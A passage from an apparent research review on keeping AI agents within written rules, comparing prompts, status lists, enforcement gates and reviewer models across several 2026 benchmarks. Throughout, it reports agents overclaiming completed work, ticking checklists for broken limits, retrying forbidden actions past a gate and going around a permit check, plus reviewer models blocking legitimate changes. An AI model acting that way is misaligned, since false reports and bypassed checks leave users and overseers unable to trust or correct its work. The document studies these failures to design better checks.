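All three additions helped, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Showing the information achieved most of the gate's gain without blocking anything. In that version, the harness displayed the relevant facts after each successful look-up or change and marked which actions the rules already prohibited. This is more than a task list, so the version falls somewhere between showing and telling.

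The override version shows why a company might still want a gate for its firmest limits. The harness rejected a forbidden action the first time and explained why, but allowed it if the agent tried again. The agent tried again nine times, and eight of those actions broke a rule. In one case, the agent cancelled a booking "as a goodwill gesture" after the customer claimed that a colleague had already agreed to it.

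The gate made no detectable difference for the smaller model, whose success rate was 73.0% without it and 75.5% with it. That model broke one of the 16 rules in only 7 of 200 runs. Most of its mistakes were wrong details in otherwise permitted changes, such as the wrong flight or payment method, and the gate couldn't detect these errors.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested showing and blocking together on the same benchmark with other models. Success on airline tasks rose from 69.0% to 74.0% for Kimi K2.5, from 66.5% to 76.0% for GLM-5 and from 61.5% to 63.0% for MiniMax M2.5, but success on telecom tasks fell by 4 to 14 points for all three. Missed actions made up 98.7% of the telecom failures under this method. There is no matching breakdown for the ordinary agents, so it isn't clear whether the method caused more omissions.

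In Uddin and colleagues' study, the gate had no rules for the telehealth tasks, so those tasks partly separate the effect of showing from that of blocking, though the study wasn't designed for this. Success on them still rose by 7.5 to 10 points. There were only 20 tasks, so this is weak evidence that displaying the facts can help without a gate.

### Knowing when to act

The other outside test measures prospective memory, the concept that Mittal's study borrowed from psychology. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) puts an agent through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks. At each step, the agent continues an everyday activity and selects any due tasks from a menu that also contains distractors. Some tasks depend on the time or on a new message, and the agent sees the time and new messages only if it checks.

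The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and wrong selections:

F1 = 2 × correct selections / (2 × correct selections + wrong selections + missed tasks)

An agent therefore can't score well by selecting everything. Average F1 across eight models was 0.60 with no help, 0.63 when the agent kept its own to-do list, and 0.65 when it could choose to receive regular reminders to check for new information. When the harness sent the reminders automatically every 30 simulated minutes, F1 fell to 0.58 and wrong selections rose from 199 to 489. No method was best for every model.

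Zhang and colleagues adapted their four versions to this week and added two others, the self-written list and a second kind of gate. One gate blocked only tasks that its records marked as done or cancelled. The other also blocked any task that the model hadn't recognised as due. The figures are averages over four runs.

| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.67 | 0.63 |
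| List the agent wrote itself | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Status list | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on status | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gate based on judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The status list was the best option for the larger model and tied with the directive for the smaller one. This time it also beat the list the agent wrote itself. It showed the agent what each task was waiting for, and the larger model's false alarms fell from about eight per run to one. But it didn't get the agent to check for new information, so the agent still missed all 15 tasks that depended on a message or other hidden update.

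The directive cut the share of tasks the larger model missed from 42% to 25%, but doubled its false alarms from about 8 to 16 per run. Only 72% of the tasks that the harness flagged as due were actually due, and the agent usually followed the directive.

Blocking selections based on the same kind of judgement did the most harm with the smaller model, which recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate blocked about 21 selections per run, about 17 of which were correct.

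These runs all repeat one simulated week, so they don't show how much the results would vary from week to week. The keyword list used to decide when to update the records was also written with that week's messages in mind, so the status list may have been more accurate than it would be with other messages.

A more elaborate system can reduce both misses and false alarms. The system in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records unfinished intentions, checks each new event against them, and reviews proposed actions before the agent takes them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised F1 on the same benchmark from 0.52 to 0.76 and cut misses and false alarms both by more than half. The system combines showing, telling and blocking, so the overall gain can't be credited to any one of them.

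At the shop, a gate can safely block a second payment of the same refund because the records show the first. The records can't show whether "the kettle still isn't right" is a new request or a complaint about the last one. In that case, it would be safer to show the agent the earlier refund and let it ask the customer.

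## Can an agent's own report that it finished the checklist be trusted?

In the purchasing projects, a step counted as done only when the harness had a receipt for it. The refund agent's checklist isn't backed by receipts, so "Case logged: yes" is only text from the model that may have skipped the step.

Stating a rule, following it and reporting truthfully on it are separate abilities, and testing one reveals little about the others. Models can nearly always state the rules in their prompt. They follow those rules less often, and when they break one, they usually don't mention it in their reports.

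### Stating a rule while breaking it

Kruthof's *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested seven models on writing research proposals. The study's earlier title, *Models Recall What They Violate*, sums up its main finding. Each of the 38 briefs set five to eight hard limits, such as limits on resources and sample size, and listed a few forbidden moves. In some runs the model wrote the proposal in one reply, and in others a scripted user pushed for changes over six turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".

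After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the brief. The last restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and nearly all of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that hit a length limit. The brief was still in the context, so the model only had to find and repeat the rules rather than remember them.

Many of the final proposals broke or stretched a limit that the model had restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of pressured runs for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, with the other models in between. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7% across models. The true rate is therefore very uncertain. By the Opus judge's ratings, 91% of the runs with a broken or stretched limit stretched it without clearly breaking it. The judges agreed more closely on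 how much compliance fell under pressure.

Agreeing to a rule is no better a sign that an agent will follow it than restating the rule. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes a test in which the user told Claude Sonnet 4 to open files one at a time. In all ten tries, the model agreed and then bypassed the instruction.

Kruthof's prompts also told the models to include a checklist of the hard limits, so the study shows how models grade themselves. In the pressured runs of five commercial models, the judge found 282 cases of a broken or stretched limit. The models' final checklists covered the limit in 229 of these cases, marking it as met in 223 and flagging a problem in none. The models also flagged none of the 4,052 listed limits that they had met, so the checklists didn't help the reader find the broken limits.

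Some of those ticks may be defensible, because people can disagree about whether a proposal stretches a limit. But human graders were stricter than the model judge. On 486 items that both graded, humans marked 61 (12.6%) as unsatisfied and the judge marked 26 (5.3%). Humans found 27 outright violations and the judge found none. There were only four human graders, including Kruthof, but the gap suggests that the judge missed many failures.

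Asking a second model to read the report may not solve the problem. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) checked by hand 99 claims that coding agents had made about their work and that a model had already judged. They found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. One explanation is that model judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent finished (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, 2026).

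### Claiming to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested reports against a simpler fact, namely whether the agent had opened the files it was supposed to review. They used five tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of infrastructure code (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
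- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan for a software team (519 files)

Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own harnesses and the four open models ran in Claude Code. The prompts asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. Each proprietary model's context window was large enough to hold all the files for a task.

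A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file reached the agent's context. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A model then compared the agent's report from each of these runs with the list of unread files. It classified 52.8% of the reports as falsely claiming a complete review, 27.5% as not mentioning the gap and 19.6% as admitting it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading.

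| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
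| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had read something from only 136 of them. A checklist item such as "All modules covered" would invite either kind of answer.

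The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files, so they could also see what users would miss.

| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claims didn't cause the misses. Runs with honest reports missed the most defects, partly because many came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. But users could see from those reports that the work needed another look, whereas the false reports gave them a reason to skip it.

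An agent can also open a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one faulty proof, in some of its reports it restated the faulty step correctly, without mentioning the change, and then approved the proof. In these reports it claimed that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step was justified, although the faulty step had no justification.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

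### What changed when agents had to delegate

The study tested one change in the instructions, though not a checklist. Six Claude and GPT models repeated the tasks with an added line that either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work.

| Outcome, out of 600 runs each | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Left at least one file unread | 342 | 195 |
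| Left files unread and gave a misleading report | 276 | 183 |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 66 | 12 |

Requiring subagents increased the number of files read and raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also reduced the total number of misleading reports, but among reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The incomplete reviews under the two instructions may also differ in other ways, such as having smaller gaps, so it is unclear whether delegation itself made the reports less honest. A developer who counted only files read would have seen an improvement and missed that agents had almost stopped admitting gaps.

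### Reports from real projects

Staged tasks may exaggerate the problem, but it also appears in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those contained two or more.

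Yang and colleagues sorted false claims into types using a separate sample of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The shares below total more than 100% because a few claims fit more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
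| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a fault without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent cited a health check on the old version as proof that a new fix was running |

This sample over-represents mistakes that users notice, so errors that are harder to spot may be more common than they are here. The agents had often done real work. In the "Done" example, 225 tests had passed, but the changes never reached the place the user had named. Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time.

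The same pattern appeared in *VISTA* (2026), where agents that built web apps had explicit instructions to check each page against its design. They didn't do the check in 73.0% of runs, and in 8.3% a check failed but the agent claimed that it had passed. The problem also occurs outside coding. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 233 of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome.

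An agent's admission of failure may be more reliable than its claim of success, so a user may have reason to trust "MISSING" on a checklist more than "DONE". The evidence is from a small number of reports. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the records contradicted nine of the coding agents' final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, looked for ten code fixes that a coordinating agent on their platform had announced as complete. They couldn't confirm four of the fixes in the file named in the announcement. Because they checked only ten claims, the true failure rate on such a platform could be from about 12% to 74%.

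The four failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two of the fixes were in a different file, and a third was in a file with the right name but in another folder. In the fourth case, the relevant code was present, and Lei and Lei couldn't reproduce their verdict of failure. The recheck therefore found wrong or ambiguous locations but no clear case of an invented fix. One of the researchers also operated the account that made the announcements, so it is unclear how far the announcements count as an agent's own reports.

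### False reports and intent to deceive

None of these studies shows that models mean to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues count a report as false when the record of the run contradicts it, without judging motives. Yang and colleagues include miscounts and hasty conclusions that a careless person could make in good faith. In the case of the faulty proof, the model may simply have recognised a familiar argument and described the usual version instead of the actual one.

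Agents also sometimes report less progress than they have made. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer service agents end every message with a tag showing the task's progress. Midway through a task, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag less than 12% of the time. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, at least 82% of the wrong but readable tags showed a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest indicated completion too early.

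Once the researchers ignored a formatting error, GPT-6 Astra's tags were always right midway through a task, but only 48% were right after the task was complete. All the wrong tags after completion described finished work as unfinished. Some of these errors may come from how the model understood the tag, because a task could count as complete when the agent had only passed the customer to a human. Either way, these errors are hard to explain as attempts to look successful.

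Smyth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training could produce false reports without any plan to mislead. If graders see only the final message, they may reward a report that sounds complete over one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders of this kind, and later rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The newer GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. There is no comparable figure for a model trained without rewards for admitting failure, so we can't tell whether those rewards helped.

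### Asking for evidence with each item

A checklist may still work if every item must carry evidence, such as a command's output. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends adding a line such as "Run the tests before reporting a task complete, and show the output" to the context file. Yang and colleagues also propose that the agent name the version it checked, the conditions of the check and anything still unverified, but they say nobody has yet tested how this affects readers' decisions.

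The most direct claim that asking for evidence works comes from Anthropic, the model's developer. Its guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises telling the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before it reports progress, and says this "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. But the guide gives no figures and doesn't describe the tasks. The full instruction also tells the model to admit skipped steps and failed tests, which may explain some of the improvement. In Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 53 incomplete runs. Repeating that test with and without Anthropic's instruction would show how much it helps.

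*Coati* (2026) has the closest published comparison, using an agent that operates phone apps. Without an audit, the agent declared 112 tasks complete, and 9 of them (8.0%) were not. With an audit that checked the agent's completion claims against evidence from the phone, 16 of the 299 accepted claims (5.4%) were false. The difference is small enough that it could be chance. The audit did reject 61 other claims, and the agent then finished 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. But the system ran this check separately, so the result doesn't settle whether an evidence field in the agent's own checklist would help.

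Real evidence can also fail to support an agent's claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line that showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean", although that line could appear when the checker had found errors. In a *Coati* run, the agent had to hide six sold listings but hid only one. Its claim of success passed an audit of the final screen because the other five were further down the page.

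A required field can even prompt a false entry, as when agents in RepoComplianceBench credited their work to another company's model. If the agent types the output itself, the evidence is again only text from the same model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a method that avoids this, in which the agent gives the location of its evidence and a separate checker retrieves the content and compares it with the claim. For the refund agent, "Case logged: yes" would become "Case logged: entry 4471", and the harness would look up the entry. The lookup would also catch replies like those of the purchasing agents, which sometimes read as if the work was finished after the gate had refused to record it.

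A fixed checklist makes omissions easier to spot than a free-form report, where an agent can leave out a skipped step without anyone noticing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Much of that is reasonable brevity, but an important action could easily be left out too. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that checking an agent requires both sufficient evidence for each claim and a list, fixed in advance, that makes missing items visible.

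Better records may not change what the agent does. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), adding a record-keeping component had no effect on any outcome, though the records would let a firm show a regulator what its agent had done.

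## Do checks outside the prompt work better?

When an agent skips written rules, or reports that it followed rules it broke, developers often use code or a second model to check compliance. In most controlled comparisons, agents broke fewer rules with an outside check than with the rules in the prompt alone. The gains ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, and some checks stopped agents from doing legitimate work.

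### Which rules code can decide

Code can check whether an agent followed a rule when the answer is in a record. For example, it can look up whether a test command ran or a form contains a customer number. Informed consent is much harder to check, because people agree in many ways and sometimes misunderstand what they are agreeing to.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, counted 43 requirements in τ²-Bench's airline policy. They judged that code could check 14 of them from the details of the proposed action alone, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. The other 29 depended on the conversation or on an earlier look-up.

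However, ten of those 29 need only a look-up rather than judgement, according to Kang and colleagues' labels. Code with access to the records could do these, for example by checking whether a payment method is in the customer's profile. The other 19 involve the conversation, such as whether the agent offered travel insurance and got an answer.

Code may be better suited to checking instructions in software projects. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) used models to turn the context files of 12 projects into 788 checks, only 93 of which needed a model's judgement. But a model had written those context files from the projects' documentation and settings, and this may have favoured rules that code can check.

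### A reviewer that reads the conversation

Kang and colleagues' system, PolicyGuard, puts a reviewing model between a customer service agent and its tools. The agent can look things up freely. When it tries to change something, such as a booking, the harness holds the call and sends the reviewer the proposed action, the conversation so far with its tool results, the full policy, and a checklist for that kind of action. A model wrote the checklists from the policy in advance.

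The reviewer marks each item as met or not met, and approves or blocks the action. An unmet item doesn't force a block if the policy doesn't require it. After a block, the agent gets a short message naming what is missing, such as the customer's answer about insurance. The reviewer has instructions to trust facts from tool results, not the customer's claims.

Kang and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks four times with each of three agents. The reviewer was always the same model as the agent, so the gains can't come from using a stronger reviewer. They also tested ToolGuard, an earlier method that compiles the policy into code that has no access to the conversation. The table shows how many tasks each agent got right in all four tries. The brackets show correct refusals, out of the 24 tasks that called for one, and correct changes, out of the other 26.

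| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23 (18 + 5) | 26 (21 + 5) | 29 (24 + 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 (23 + 13) | 29 (24 + 5) | 39 (24 + 15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 (18 + 6) | 22 (19 + 3) | 30 (24 + 6) |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled every refusal task correctly, and 13 of the 15 extra successes were refusals. It helped little on tasks where the agent had to make a change. Gemini's average single-try success rate stayed about the same (70.0% without the reviewer and 69.5% with it), so its gain came from more consistent results.

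The benefit almost disappeared in the other two kinds of customer service. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and reviewer, the agent passed 69 of 114 tasks in retail, up from 68, and 23 of 114 in telecom, up from 22. A difference of one task could easily be chance, though Kang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method transfers.

In a test of whether a separate reviewer was necessary, GPT-5.4 reviewed its own pending changes with the same policy and checklist. It passed 25 airline tasks, compared with 23 with no check and 29 with the separate reviewer. This suggests that the separate reviewer did more than give the model another chance to think, though the evidence is a difference of four tasks on one model.

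The reviewer also had to see the conversation. In a version without a checklist, Kang and colleagues hid the customer's and agent's messages from the reviewer. The agent then failed all 104 runs that required a change, but it had succeeded in 26% of them when the reviewer could read the messages. The agent still handled 99% of the runs that required a refusal correctly, so this reviewer would have looked excellent in a test that counted only forbidden actions.

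### What the reviewer gets wrong

In one task, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", but the reviewer blocked the change because the customer hadn't replied with the single word "yes". In another, the reviewer told the agent to offer insurance again after the customer had declined it. Gemini passed both tasks in all four tries without the reviewer, but with the reviewer it passed the first task only once and the second only twice.

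On tasks that required a change, PolicyGuard blocked 36% to 55% of attempted changes, depending on the agent, and ToolGuard blocked 74% to 79%. Some of these blocks were justified, because an agent can skip a required step before making a legitimate change. Kang and colleagues don't give an overall rate of wrong blocks.

The generated checklist probably caused some of the mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy by hand and found that it covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, covered eight partly and missed one. Five of its 48 items were at least partly stricter than the policy, and it gave the wrong free baggage allowance for some passengers.

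It is also unclear how much the checklist helps the reviewer. In a small test, Gemini attempted each of the 26 change tasks twice. It passed nine tasks both times when the reviewer had only the policy text, nine when the reviewer also had a checklist written by Gemini, and ten when the checklist was written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A difference of one task doesn't show that the checklist format helped.

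That test left out the refusal tasks, where a benefit seems more likely. In the main experiment, Gemini passed 18 of the 24 refusal tasks when its reviewer had only the policy and all 24 when the reviewer also had a checklist. But a reviewer with a checklist has to write a verdict on each item, so the extra reasoning could explain the improvement.

### Rules compiled into code

ToolGuard cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 36 tasks to 29 because it blocked too many legitimate changes. Zhang and colleagues' enforcement gate didn't reduce success on the same airline tasks, perhaps because it covered only rules that code could check. Developers who compile a policy into code may therefore get better results if they leave out rules that depend on the conversation.

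Sharma tested ContextCov, which compiles each rule in a coding agent's context file into a small program that blocks a forbidden command or finds forbidden code. It uses a model for the few rules that need judgement. Sharma ran GPT-5.2 on 300 programming tasks in three versions. One had only the context file, and the other two added up to five rounds of feedback, either from a critic, Claude Opus 4.5, or from the compiled checks.

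| Outcome | Context file only | Critic | Compiled checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code passed every compiled check | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Critic found no violations | 29.2% | 50.3% | 30.1% |
| Agent solved the task | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |

The 88.3% shows that agents usually fix what a check points out. It is weaker evidence that they followed the project's rules better, because the same checks gave the feedback and scored the code. The compiled checks made almost no difference to the critic's judgement. Sharma attributes this to the critic objecting to other things.

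Sharma also concludes that the critic made compliance worse, but this rests on a doubtful number. The critic version has 151 clean results out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations under both measures, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

The checks were sometimes wrong. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code and agreed with 82.8%, so about one flag in six was false. Some false flags occur because the checks are designed to apply ambiguous rules strictly. For example, a rule to use one tool for installing packages blocks the alternatives everywhere, even if the developer meant it for only one folder. Sharma didn't measure how many real violations the checks missed.

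The agent solved 172 tasks with the compiled checks and 159 with the context file alone. Sharma reports the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.031), but made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. It is safer to conclude only that the checks didn't reduce task success overall. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed without them, but failed nine that it had solved.

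### The same rules with and without a check

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, because the scorer didn't see the results of the checks. The system turns a user's corrections, such as "clean temporary files before finishing", into lasting rules. Code checks only the simplest rules, such as word limits and required fields. A model checks most of the others, and a rule with no reliable check stays in the prompt as ordinary text.

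The agents received the relevant rules either as text alone or as text plus checks that could reject an action or ask for a revision. The tests used two benchmarks: ClawArena, in which the information available to the agent keeps changing, and the travel-planning tasks in MemoryArena. The figures show how often an agent's answer or files broke at least one of the user's rules.

| Model | ClawArena, text only | ClawArena, with checks | MemoryArena, text only | MemoryArena, with checks |
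|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.8% | 34.7% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 39.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7% | 68.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

The checks cut violations by 15 or 16 points on ClawArena. They helped much less on MemoryArena, where agents already followed most of the rules. Task scores changed by less than a point, so the checks don't appear to have made the agents' work worse. The versions with checks used more computation, which could explain part of the gain. Even with checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke a rule in more than two thirds of cases on ClawArena.

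How a check responds to a violation also matters. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested seven models on step-by-step procedures that used simple arithmetic tools. They scored compliance as the share of rules followed, with more weight on rules about the order and number of steps. One gate blocked a wrong call and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. A stricter gate ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

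| Model | No gate | Block and explain | Stop after repeated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |

Blocking with an explanation helped five of the seven models. The other two, which already had the highest scores, did slightly worse. Average compliance was 76% with no gate, 85% with the gate that gave an explanation, and 75% with the stricter gate, which often ended a run before the model could recover. The gate that gave an explanation raised the share of correct final answers by only 1.9 points, so following the procedure more closely didn't always produce the right result.

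These results fit what Yang and colleagues found with RepoComplianceBench, where one message naming the broken rule got most agents to run checks they had skipped. Much of an outside check's value may come from telling the agent exactly what it missed while it can still fix it.

There is little controlled evidence on ordinary hooks. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports that switching a hook on or off for the same task in OpenCode made almost no difference. The equivalent comparison wasn't possible in Claude Code because the hook never ran for the helper agents that did the work. A developer should confirm that a hook runs before relying on it.

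Numerical limits are easier to enforce in code. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two similar coding systems, one that enforced a step limit in code and one that stated the limit only in its prompts. In the second system, one phase ran for 67 steps despite a limit of 30. The systems also differed in other ways, but code can stop an agent at step 30 regardless of what the model outputs.

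### A permit check that failed in both directions

A check in code can enforce the wrong thing. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a check he built for an app he develops with Claude. Every code change needed a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that its tests had passed.

Over about three weeks, agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around the check nine times. Many of Meiklejohn's repairs added either more text to the context file or a safeguard that agents had to choose to install. Agents could ignore both, so these repairs weren't enforcement gates as defined here. Another repair rejected every change, including valid ones.

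The check later worked as designed and approved a change that left every page of the app blank. The permit was valid and the tests had passed, but no test covered whether the finished page appeared. Dhuri saw a similar gap when Codex passed its own tests but failed the hidden tests for the same task.

The outage happened during a live concert, while people were using the app. Reverting the change the normal way would have meant waiting for the permit check and the other automated tests, so Meiklejohn restored earlier versions directly on the hosting service.

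In Meiklejohn's account, the errors changed from missing permits to valid permits for broken code. Readers can't tell from it how often such checks fail, because it covers one project and he doesn't say how many changes the check handled correctly. He also admits that Claude wrote most of the repairs and that he approved them.

### What outside checks cost

The most visible cost is time. The table shows the average time per task, including any work the agent had to redo.

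| Check | Without the check | With the check | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 | 32 seconds | 45 seconds | 40% |
| PolicyGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 seconds | 58 seconds | 49% |
| PolicyGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 seconds | 112 seconds | 66% |
| ContextCov's compiled checks | 328 seconds | 422 seconds | 29% |
| Critic in the ContextCov study | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 41% |

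An extra minute and a half is probably acceptable for a coding agent that works unattended. The refund agent has a customer waiting, so an extra 13 to 45 seconds could matter more.

The extra model calls were fairly cheap. PolicyGuard raised the cost of 200 airline runs from $10.83 to $13.08 with GPT-5.4, about one cent more per run, and by about 7% with the other two agents. Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer removed almost all of the added delay for GPT-5.4, but the agent then passed 26 tasks instead of 29, which halved the reviewer's benefit.

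Upkeep is harder to estimate, and none of these studies measured it. ContextCov regenerates checks only for rules that have changed, but someone still has to find the false checks among hundreds. Elkoussy and Perez note that real deployments would need experts to write the rules for their gates. A person also needs to review PolicyGuard's checklist, because Kang and colleagues found errors in it.

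False refusals may do the most harm, though how much depends on the job. A coding agent can rewrite a line that a check wrongly rejected, but a customer may give up when asked to confirm the same thing twice. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent partway through a transaction can leave records inconsistent. If a gate stopped the refund agent after it paid a customer but before it logged the case, the next agent might pay again. The shop should run its checks before the payment and let the agent finish the log afterwards.
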